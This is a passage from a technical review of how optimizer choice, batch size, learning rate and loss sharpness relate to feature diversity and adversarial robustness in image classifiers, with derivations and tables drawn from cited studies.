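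$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one of them holds 99% of the total, the value falls to 1.06. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, effective rank was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. Muon's features were both the most varied and the most robust, but effective rank can't explain the whole robustness ranking, because SGD's features were less robust than Adam's despite being more varied.

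### What the matched-loss theorem proves

Ruan and colleagues also proved a result that compares optimizers at equal training loss for a linear classifier. The classes form $m$ blocks of $n$ classes each, as dog breeds form a block within a set of animals. Each input contains a feature of strength $a$ shared by its whole block and a feature of strength $b$ unique to its class, with $a \le b$. Training starts from zero weights and uses no momentum, so Adam becomes signGD.

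At every moment, two numbers describe the classifier: $u$, how strongly it separates classes within a block, and $v$, how strongly it separates blocks. Their ratio depends on the optimizer:

$$\Big(\frac vu\Big)_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}, \qquad \Big(\frac vu\Big)_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}$$

Many examples share each block feature, so its gradient is strong. Muon takes equal steps in all singular directions of the gradient, which limits the resulting imbalance. Gradient descent starts with a ratio of $1+a^2n/b^2$ and stays above Muon's ratio until the loss is extremely small. At equal loss, a higher ratio means a smaller margin over the closest competing class and a lower effective rank. Muon therefore has the largest margin and the highest effective rank.

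For example, with 100 blocks of 100 classes and $a=b=1$, at a loss of 0.1, Muon's logit for the correct class exceeds the other logits in its block by 10.5 and those in other blocks by 11.5. The corresponding margins for Adam are 6.9 and 13.9.

These are margins in the logits. Dividing each margin by the length of the corresponding weight difference gives a distance in input space. In this example, the nearest boundary is $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71) away in L2 distance for all three optimizers. Muon's larger margin comes with proportionally larger weights. Adam's distance falls below the others only if $a$ is less than about $0.41b$. The theorem therefore supports the margin measurements but doesn't prove that Muon is more robust to small changes in the input.

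### When learning all features at once backfires

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) found cases where SGD's simplicity bias helps. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

To see what this means for spurious cues, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit, whose location revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature. SGD relied on the digit for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. As they brightened the pixel, it became the stronger feature and Muon overtook SGD. This comparison involves oracle selection, because picking the peak requires test data without the spurious cue.

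Muon also did worse when a task had a hidden common structure. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Transformers trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but those trained with Muon performed poorly on −2 because they had learned the steps more separately.

According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small batches can make Muon learn stronger features before weaker ones, which restores a simplicity bias.

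### Why the same tendency can help or hurt

A small example shows how these results fit with the case against adaptive methods. Suppose a classifier uses one feature that always has size 1 and the sign of the label. Its L2 radius is 1. Now give equal weight to a second feature with the same sign and size $s$. The radius becomes:

$$\frac{1+s}{\sqrt2}$$

If $s = 0.8$, the radius rises to 1.27. If $s = 0.1$, it falls to 0.78, because an attacker can change the second feature by much more than its normal size. But if the first feature disappears, as in the earlier camera example, the second still gives the right label in both cases. Spreading weight to a weak feature can therefore protect against the loss of another feature while making attacks easier.

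Ma and colleagues' frequency tests resemble the case of small $s$, since high frequencies carry little of the signal in natural images. In Dominoes, the photos are worth learning because they remain reliable when the digit is wrong. The faint pixel is also an extra feature, but it is spurious, so giving it weight makes the network less reliable after the shift.

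## Batch size, learning rate, sharpness and vulnerability to attack

Robustness can also vary between networks trained with the same optimizer. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, trained one network at several batch sizes. Its accuracy under an FGSM attack was 30.38% when trained with batches of 16 images and 3.77% with batches of 2,048, although its clean accuracy was almost the same. They connect the difference to sharpness, which depends on both the learning rate and the batch size.

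### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight and equals $\tfrac12 hw^2$, so that its curvature is $h$ and its minimum is at zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. The weight shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires:

$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but shrinks to 0.5% of its initial size in 50 steps. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, and it grows 117-fold in 50 steps. With many weights, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so training is stable only if the curvature along the sharpest direction is below the limit. Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, which is 38 for $\mu = 0.9$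 and $\eta = 0.1$.

The limit still matters for neural networks, even though their loss isn't quadratic. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset. Sharpness kept rising until it reached about $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. In one run with $\eta = 0.01$, the weights began to oscillate when sharpness passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later before falling again, unevenly. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in another run, sharpness immediately started rising again, which shows that the larger learning rate had been holding it down.

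Cohen and colleagues don't know why sharpness tends to rise, but it can rise very far. When they trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps, sharpness went from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With a learning rate low enough to keep sharpness below the limit throughout, training would need at least 16,622 steps. It took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5. At any practical learning rate, then, sharpness in such a network reaches the limit.

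With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls again at the end of training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the logit margins grow. For two classes, the second derivative with respect to the margin is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. A low final sharpness can therefore come from large margins rather than a large learning rate.

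### Noise from small batches

Under SGD, higher learning rates and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. One proposed explanation is that noise makes SGD unstable at a lower sharpness. However, sharpness doesn't settle at a value predictable from the hyperparameters.

A single weight is enough to see how this could work. Suppose each training example has its own quadratic loss with its minimum at zero. The curvatures have mean $h$ and standard deviation $ch$. In a random batch of $B$ examples, the average curvature has variance $c^2h^2/B$, so a step multiplies the expected squared weight by $(1-\eta h)^2 + \eta^2c^2h^2/B$. This is below 1 only if:

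$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+c^2/B}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 4$, the limit is 18.8 for batches of 256, 10 for batches of 16 and 1.2 for single examples. The limit depends only on the learning rate when $B$ is much larger than $c^2$. When $B$ is much smaller, the limit is about $2B/(c^2\eta)$, so it depends on the ratio $\eta/B$.

The same ratio appears when the noise is added up over many steps. The variance of the batch gradient is proportional to $1/B$, so the random part of one step has a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the accumulated variance is proportional to $\eta/B$. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) modelled SGD as a continuous random process and concluded that $\eta/B$ largely determines how wide the final minimum is. In its experiments,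 higher ratios led to flatter minima and often to better accuracy on new data.

Their third factor is the covariance of the gradients, which describes how gradients vary across examples. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) found support for a more general relationship that includes the Hessian, and reported that the three-factor version may fail outside a special case. The ratio is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but two runs with the same ratio won't always reach equally flat minima.

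### Adam has a different limit

Adam's division by $\sqrt v$ gives each weight its own effective learning rate. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the stability limit for Adam applies to a rescaled Hessian:

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\big) \approx \frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}, \qquad P = \operatorname{diag}\big(\sqrt v + \epsilon\big)$$

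The left side is the preconditioned sharpness. With the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it settles near $38/\eta$ when Adam uses the full dataset at every step. It tends to be lower in minibatch training, especially with small batches.

At Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 38,000. If we ignore $\epsilon$ and interactions between weights, a weight with a typical gradient of 0.001 can have a raw curvature of up to 38, while one with a typical gradient of 0.1 can have up to 3,800. The learning rate alone therefore does not limit ordinary sharpness.

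Adam can also raise its own sharpness limit during training. If the curvature becomes too high, the weights oscillate and produce large gradients. These increase $\sqrt v$, which shortens Adam's steps until training is stable again, without any move to a flatter region. In the 2022 experiments, ordinary sharpness kept rising while preconditioned sharpness stayed level. At higher learning rates, Adam sometimes moved to a flatter region instead. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam's ability to adjust its limit, along with momentum, may be why it tolerates a wide range of settings.

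Cohen and colleagues compared Adam to gradient descent with momentum on two networks. For a given training speed, Adam reached sharper solutions on both. But gradient descent with a low learning rate reached sharper solutions than Adam with a high one. The difference in raw sharpness between an SGD run and an Adam run therefore depends heavily on their settings, and it doesn't show which run was closer to its stability limit.

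### Batch size and accuracy under attack

Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at eight batch sizes. Every version reached 100% training accuracy. The table gives sharpness on the training data, the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input on test images, and test accuracy with and without FGSM at two L-infinity radii:

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Sharpness | Input gradient | FGSM, radius 0.005 | FGSM, radius 0.02 |
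|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68% | 0.64 | 20.41 | 52.67% | 30.38% |
| 32 | 76.77% | 0.97 | 23.55 | 52.91% | 31.23% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 0.77 | 21.47 | 54.14% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 1.33 | 13.98 | 50.63% | 25.20% |
| 256 | 78.54% | 3.34 | 14.08 | 47.38% | 19.99% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 16.88 | 10.42 | 43.41% | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 51.67 | 13.33 | 35.80% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 80.18 | 18.08 | 29.40% | 3.77% |

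Clean accuracy can't explain the drop, since it differs by only 0.37 points between the first and last rows. The drop appears at both radii. But accuracy under attack rises slightly as the batch size increases to 64, and only then starts to fall.

Two other networks gave similar results. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 64 to 2,048 raised sharpness from 0.49 to 44.30 and lowered accuracy under FGSM at radius 0.2 from 53% to 19%, while clean accuracy stayed near 99%. On a second CIFAR-10 network, increasing it from 256 to 2,048 lowered accuracy at radius 0.02 from 38% to 16% and barely changed clean accuracy. Yao and colleagues ran every experiment at least three times and found consistent results, though their tables don't show how much the results varied between runs.

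The CIFAR-100 results are less useful. The rows for batch sizes 256 and 512 have the same clean accuracy, sharpness and test accuracy under attack, which suggests a copying error. The conference version of the paper by Yao and colleagues repeats these values. Only the rows for 64 and 128 are clearly separate measurements, and accuracy under attack at radius 0.02 fell only from 34.48% at batch size 64 to 33.73% at 128.

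Yao and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved networks to flatter points. On another CIFAR-10 network, ten extra passes of training with FGSM examples raised accuracy under a ten-step version of the attack from 4.46% to 63.44%, but lowered clean accuracy from 79.46% to 71.82%. Flatness and robustness increased together in this experiment too, but adversarial training acts directly on the network's response to changed inputs, so the flatness could be a by-product.

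### What changed along with the batch size

Yao and colleagues used the same starting learning rate for every batch size. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) later retrained two of the networks. Their paper, *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, gives the starting rate as 0.01, halved every five passes through the data, with a momentum of 0.9. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, therefore fell 128-fold between batches of 16 and 2,048. The experiment shows what happens when a developer enlarges the batch and changes nothing else, but it can't show whether a large batch is harmful in itself.

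Sharpness rose 125-fold over the same range, a similar overall increase, but it did not rise in proportion to batch size. It only doubled when batch size increased eightfold from 16 to 128, but rose fivefold when batch size doubled from 256 to 512. The full-batch stability limit can't explain the final sharpness values either, because with these settings it starts at 380 and rises whenever the learning rate falls.

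Some of the difference in sharpness may come from unequal margins. Yao and colleagues trained each network until the training loss was 0.001 "or better", without weight decay. If the small-batch networks ended with a lower loss, they had larger margins and would look flatter for that reason alone. Margins probably don't explain the whole difference, because sharpness measured on test images rose by a similar factor, from 32.78 to 3,769.

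Large margins could also have weakened FGSM by making the cross-entropy gradient vanish numerically. Yao and colleagues report that the ten-step attack led to the same conclusions about batch size, but that attack may not have worked properly. In a separate test on MNIST, it left 77.27% accuracy, while single-step FGSM left 60.37%. A multi-step attack that does less damage than a single-step one is a warning sign of gradient masking, although a badly chosen step size could have the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the ten-step attack left 4.46% accuracy and FGSM left 15.25%, so single-step accuracies like those in the table can be much too high.

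The length of the input gradients doesn't explain the drop. The average over test images was about the same at both ends of the table, and at a batch size of 512 it was half what it was at 16, even though the network was much easier to attack. Yao and colleagues conjecture that large-batch training makes the decision boundaries less stable in a way that gradient length doesn't measure.

The measure has a serious weakness. Because of the factor $1-p_y$, the loss gradient is tiny for confident correct answers but not for confident errors. On training images, all of which the network classifies correctly, the average gradient length at a batch size of 16 was 0.05, about 400 times lower than on test images. The test average must therefore come mostly from images that the network already gets wrong or is unsure about, which need little or no perturbation to be misclassified. As with the Lipschitz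 bound, a fairer measure would account for the logit margins.

### Retuning the learning rate for large batches

Two common rules adjust the learning rate $\eta$ when the batch size $B$ increases. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Goyal and colleagues observed a linear rule in a deep ResNet, while Hoffer and colleagues proposed a square-root rule on theoretical grounds. The linear rule keeps $\eta/B$ constant, and the square-root rule keeps $\eta^2/B$, and therefore the variance of the noise in a single step, constant. For a batch 128 times as large, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by 128 and the square-root rule multiplies it by about 11.3.

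*Width of minima reached by stochastic gradient descent*, a later paper by Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, found that SGD performs similarly at different batch sizes if the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, is constant. This can't hold for arbitrarily large batches, because raising the learning rate lowers the stability limit on sharpness. With a momentum of 0.9, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1.28 lowers the limit from 380 to about 3. When Yao and colleagues scaled the learning rate for very large batches, clean accuracy was 75.2% at a batch size of 8,000 but 10%, the same as guessing, at 10,000. Without scaling, it was 75.61% at 10,000 and fell to 55.23% at 50,000.

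Kamath and colleagues tested whether a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, also preserves robustness. They trained four networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. They confirmed that accuracy under FGSM falls as the batch grows under the original settings, although their accuracies differed from Yao and colleagues'. When they kept $\eta/B$ at 0.00015625 (a learning rate of 0.01 for batches of 64), clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and sharpness all varied very little with batch size.

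Large batches therefore don't necessarily make a network vulnerable. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the noise matters, because Kamath and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes. On their 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that takes 62,500 steps with batches of 64 and only about 2,000 with batches of 2,048. At a fixed learning rate, the large-batch network gets about 1/32 as much training, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. Keeping $\eta/B$ constant equalizes both this quantity and the noise. The title of a 2017 paper by Hoffer and colleagues, *Train Longer, Generalize Better*, suggests that training length matters for clean accuracy, and it could matter for robustness too.

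Kamath and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the sharpness explanation. When they trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed learning rate, larger batches increased sharpness but also increased accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. Higher momentum at a fixed learning rate usually reduced sharpness and improved robustness, as one would expect, since momentum lengthens the steps. With a constant ratio, momentum made little consistent difference.

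A stronger follow-up test would tune the learning rate for each batch size, train to equal loss and use AutoAttack at several radii, but few researchers seem to have run one. The result might also depend on the type of attack, since Zimmer and Karame found that higher learning rates improve robustness to query attacks but reduce it against transfer attacks.

There is more evidence on batch size in adversarial training, where the effects are small. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) scaled the learning rate with the batch size and found that robust accuracy was 0.88 points higher with batches of 512 than with batches of 128. With extra unlabelled data, the largest batch size, 1,024, was best. On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048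 added about 1 point, but results were slightly worse at 512 and 8,192. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that 128 works well on CIFAR-10 and that scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size can help at other sizes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), which studies data with many examples of some classes and few of others, found that batches of 64 and 128 did about equally well and beat larger ones. The best batch size thus varies between tasks, and the reported gains are all far smaller than the 27-point gap that Yao and colleagues measured after ordinary training.

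## Does a flat solution imply low sensitivity to inputs?

In the large-batch experiments, sharpness and vulnerability to attack rose together. Sharpness could cause this vulnerability only if the network's sensitivity to its weights limited its sensitivity to its inputs. The first layer provides this link because it multiplies the inputs by weights.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the first layer computes $W_1x$, and the output $f$ depends on $x$ only through this product. Let $\gamma$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $W_1x$. The chain rule gives:

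$$\nabla_{W_1} f = \gamma x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top \gamma$$

The first has size $\|\gamma\|\,\|x\|$, and the second has size at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\gamma\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest singular value of $W_1$. Therefore:

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

If tiny changes in the first layer's weights $W_1$ hardly affect the output, then tiny changes in the input $x$ hardly affect it either, unless $W_1$ is large or $x$ is small.

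To connect this to sharpness, suppose the network fits all $n$ training examples exactly and the loss is half the squared error. The trace of the Hessian $H$ (the sum of its eigenvalues) then equals the average squared length of the weight gradients, so:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

SGD can settle only where its steps are stable, which requires the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian to be at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The curvature along any single weight can't exceed that eigenvalue, so the Hessian's trace, which sums these curvatures over all $p$ weights, is at most $2p/\eta$. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the upper bound on the average input gradient. This guarantee is extremely weak, since with 10 million weights and $\eta = 0.1$ it allows a trace as high as 200 million.

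Small batches add a second restriction. If the expected squared fluctuations of the weights are to stay bounded, the output's gradient $a_{ij}$ with respect to weight $j$ on example $i$ must satisfy:

$$\frac1n\sum_i a_{ij}^4 \le \frac{4B}{\eta^2}$$

This rules out solutions in which a few examples have very large gradients. Suppose one example in 1,000 has a gradient of $G$ for some weight and the rest have a gradient of zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first limit allows $G$ up to 141. The second lowers the maximum to 80 for batches of 100 and to 25 for batches of one.

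Ma and Ying compared weight and input gradients in a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size. The two gradients were strongly correlated, and both were smallest with high learning rates and small batches. On FashionMNIST, the average norm of $W_1$ grew from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps and then barely changed.

### Extending the argument to every layer

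Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They define geometric complexity as the average squared size of the logits' gradient with respect to the input, measured on the training data. Their inequality uses every layer:

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \le \frac{\|\nabla_w f\|^2}{T_1^2 + \dots + T_L^2}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(d,k)}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+\|h_i\|^2}}{\|W_i\|\,\|h_i'\|}$$

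Here $d$ and $k$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, $h_i$ is the input to layer $i$, and $h_i'$ is its derivative with respect to $x$. With one output and only the first layer, this is Ma and Ying's inequality with an extra 1 for the bias.

They combine it with an earlier result about gradient descent. Because its steps have finite length, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing a slightly different loss:

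$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla_w L\|^2$$

The extra term favours small weight gradients of the loss. This puts pressure on the input gradients only if the gradients of different examples and different logits do not cancel too much and the sum of the $T_i^2$ does not shrink faster than the squared weight gradients. Under these conditions, the pressure should grow with $\eta/B$. It fades as the network fits its training data because it has the squared prediction errors as a factor.

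Dherin and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. They repeated most of their experiments with momentum and with Adam and reached very similar conclusions. They didn't test the networks against adversarial attacks, and they point out that a network with low geometric complexity can still have outputs that change steeply where there are no training data.

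### From the training points to an attack

An attack moves the input a finite distance, so a small gradient at a training image isn't enough. Ma and Ying extend their result to nearby inputs by turning a change in the input into a change in the weights:

$$W_1(x+\delta) = \Big(W_1 + \frac{W_1\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x$$

The weight change equivalent to an input perturbation $\delta$ has size at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. For an image with L2 norm 30, a first-layer norm of 2 and an L2 attack of radius 0.5, that is about 0.03. If the weight gradients don't grow much over this distance, the input gradients stay limited too. But sharpness is measured only at the minimum, so it doesn't show whether this condition holds. It also averages the effect of one weight change over all images, whereas an attacker chooses a different change for each image. Going from this average to a guarantee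 for each of 50,000 training images weakens the limit on the input gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 224. For test images, the argument works only if each lies close to a training image.

Some measurements by Yao and colleagues show how much can change within an attack radius. They also attacked the training images of their CIFAR-10 network, where the inequality should be most useful:

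| Batch size | Sharpness | Input gradient of the loss, training images | Accuracy on attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 48.07% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 33.15% |
| 512 | 16.88 | 0.04 | 14.17% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 0.06 | 4.14% |

The attack was FGSM with an L-infinity radius of 0.02, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.11. If the gradient stayed constant over that distance, the loss would rise by at most about 0.07 on average. A network misclassifies an image only when it gives the correct class a probability below one half, which means a loss above 0.69. Yet the attack succeeded on 96% of training images at the largest batch size, so the gradient must have grown greatly within that distance.

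Curvature with respect to the input might explain this growth. Zimmer and Karame draw on both theoretical papers to argue that the largest Hessian eigenvalue with respect to the weights and the largest with respect to the input rise and fall together, and they support this with networks trained at different learning rates. Yao and colleagues' batch-size experiments don't fit this well. On the network in the table, sharpness in the weights rose 125-fold while input curvature at training images rose only from 2.69 to 5.18. On their second CIFAR-10 network, sharpness rose from 0.62 to 4.30 while input curvature fell from 12.10 to 0.145. The relationship found across learning rates may therefore not hold across batch sizes.

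### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that one function can have many different values of sharpness. Their argument uses ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons compute $\max(0, z)$. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the neuron's output by $\alpha$, so one can multiply the first layer by $\alpha$, divide the second by $\alpha$, and get the same output for every input. The Hessian does change:

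$$H \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1}I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I\end{pmatrix} H \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1}I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I\end{pmatrix}$$

Take the network $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$ with one training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. It fits whenever $ab = 1$ and both weights are positive, and its sharpness is then $a^2+b^2$, which is also the trace. The table compares three rescaled versions:

| $a$ | $b$ | Sharpness | Upper limit on the squared input gradient | Actual squared input gradient |
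|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |

All three networks compute $\max(0,x)$, so every attack affects them equally. The upper bound from the trace inequality holds in each row but can be very loose.

The example shows that a sharp network can be robust. It doesn't show that a flat network can be vulnerable, because in this small model $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2ab$, so low sharpness implies a small input gradient.

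Low sharpness offers no such protection in the two-feature model from the introduction, where two equally sharp solutions differ twentyfold in input sensitivity. Ma and Ying's inequality is consistent with this difference only because its bound includes $\|W_1\|$, which also differs twentyfold. In a linear model, both sides of the inequality equal the length of the weight vector, so flatness does not affect the bound.

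### Can hyperparameters rescale a network?

Yao and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that such rescaling doesn't happen when one trains the same model and changes only the hyperparameters. Ma and Ying give a reason to believe this. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves a balance between neighbouring layers of a ReLU network. For example, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant in the two-weight model.

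With larger steps, the balance can change. Remove the ReLU, so that $f(x) = abx$, and write $e = ab-1$ for the error. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$. Now start from $a = 5$ and $b = 0.202$, where the error is 0.01 and the sharpness about 25:

- With $\eta = 0.05$, the stability limit is 40. The error vanishes within a few steps, and sharpness stays at 25.
- With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. The error grows and oscillates for about 20 steps, which makes the weights more equal, and training settles at a sharpness of about 13.

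Both runs end with $f(x) = x$. The higher learning rate halved the sharpness but did not affect robustness, so changing only a hyperparameter can rescale a network.

Batch normalization also allows a network's sharpness to change without changing its output. If a batch normalization layer follows a set of filters, doubling the filters leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature in those weights by four. Weight decay shrinks the filters, so it can make the network sharper in the same way. This may help explain a result in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017). On a DenseNet, which uses batch normalization, larger batches increased sharpness, as expected, but regularized networks tended to be sharper than unregularized ones and still generalized better.

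Yao and colleagues used no weight decay and the same starting learning rate for every batch size, so their reply is more plausible for their own experiment than in general. However, they measured sharpness with raw Hessian eigenvalues, so a difference in sharpness could come from a change in the scale of the weights or from a change in the function.

### Scale-invariant measures of sharpness

Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the worst-case version, it is the largest rise in loss when no weight changes by more than a fraction $\rho$:

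$$S_{\max} = \max_{|\Delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w+\Delta) - L(w)$$

In each of the three rescaled networks above, a 10% change in both weights raises the loss by up to 0.022. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that this invariance also holds for the common rescalings in ResNets and, approximately, in vision transformers. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits, so they also compute a version that first divides each input's logits by their standard deviation across classes.

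Adaptive sharpness is sometimes closer to input sensitivity than the Hessian is. In the two-feature model, if the features have size 1, changing every weight by a fraction $\rho$ of its value can shift the output of the solution (0.5, 0.5) by $\rho$ and that of (10.5, −9.5) by $20\rho$. An L-infinity attack of radius $\rho$ can shift the outputs by the same amounts. But adaptive sharpness can't reveal a large weight on a feature that is always zero in the training data, because any change to that weight is multiplied by zero.

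The definition of sharpness determines which attack it corresponds to. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a network with output $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, which is a linear model with weights $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. For small weight changes and data that vary equally in all directions, average-case adaptive sharpness depends on the L2 norm of $\beta$, and worst-case adaptive sharpness depends on its largest absolute entry. With another choice of scaling, the average-case version gives the L1 norm. By the duality between weight norms and attack norms, the L2 norm corresponds to L2 attacks, the largest absolute entry to L1 attacks, and the L1 norm to L-infinity attacks. A solution can be flat by one measure and sharp by another.

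### Correlations across trained networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts errors in practice. They used a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when flatter models make fewer errors. In none of their main experiments did the flattest models reliably do best:

| Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Correlation near zero or negative, on ordinary and shifted images |
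| 72 CLIP models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay and others | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on three shifted datasets |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed | Correlation at most 0.04, although error on one shifted test ranged from 45% to 95% |

CLIP is a model pretrained on captioned images, and BERT is a pretrained language model. The shifted image datasets contain sketches, artistic renditions and photos that classifiers often misclassify.

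The CLIP result probably reflects the learning rate. Higher rates produced flatter models but also changed the pretrained features more, and those features were robust because CLIP had learned them from a much larger dataset. A higher learning rate can therefore make a model flatter while also making it less robust.

They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the logits. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalization. On corrupted images, the relationship was even less clear.

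Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed sharpness on purpose and checked whether clean test accuracy changed with it. They trained a convolutional network without batch normalization to 99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. With batches of 100, higher learning rates lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, they still lowered sharpness, but accuracy levelled off. When learning rate and batch size rose in proportion, sharpness fell and accuracy stayed the same. (Kamath and colleagues found little change in sharpness when they kept this ratio constant.)

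On Fashion-MNIST, randomly dropping 70% of the hidden neurons during training gave a flatter but less accurate network than dropping 10%. Adding batch normalization changed accuracy but had little effect on sharpness. Kaur and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the correlation between sharpness and generalization no longer held when researchers switched from SGD to Adam. This is another reason not to compare these two optimizers by raw sharpness.

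These studies measured clean accuracy or accuracy under distribution shift, so flatness could still be linked to adversarial robustness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found such a link among adversarially trained networks, with correlation coefficients of 0.85 and 0.87 between flatness and robustness. Early stopping and weight decay improved both, although some activation functions made networks flatter without clearly making them more robust. But the study measured flatness by how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights change. This measure already depends on how the network responds to changed inputs, so the result doesn't show that flatness of the ordinary training loss predicts robustness.

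### Flat regions around adversarial examples

Sharpness can also be measured at a single input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, followed it during an attack. Their measure, relative sharpness, covers the weights $W$ of one late layer and compensates for their size. With cross-entropy loss, features $\phi$ entering the layer and class probabilities $p_j$, it is:

$$\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

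Four convolutional networks were trained with SGD and attacked with ten steps of PGD at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had passed through a sharp region near the decision boundary and entered a flat one where the network still misclassified the inputs.

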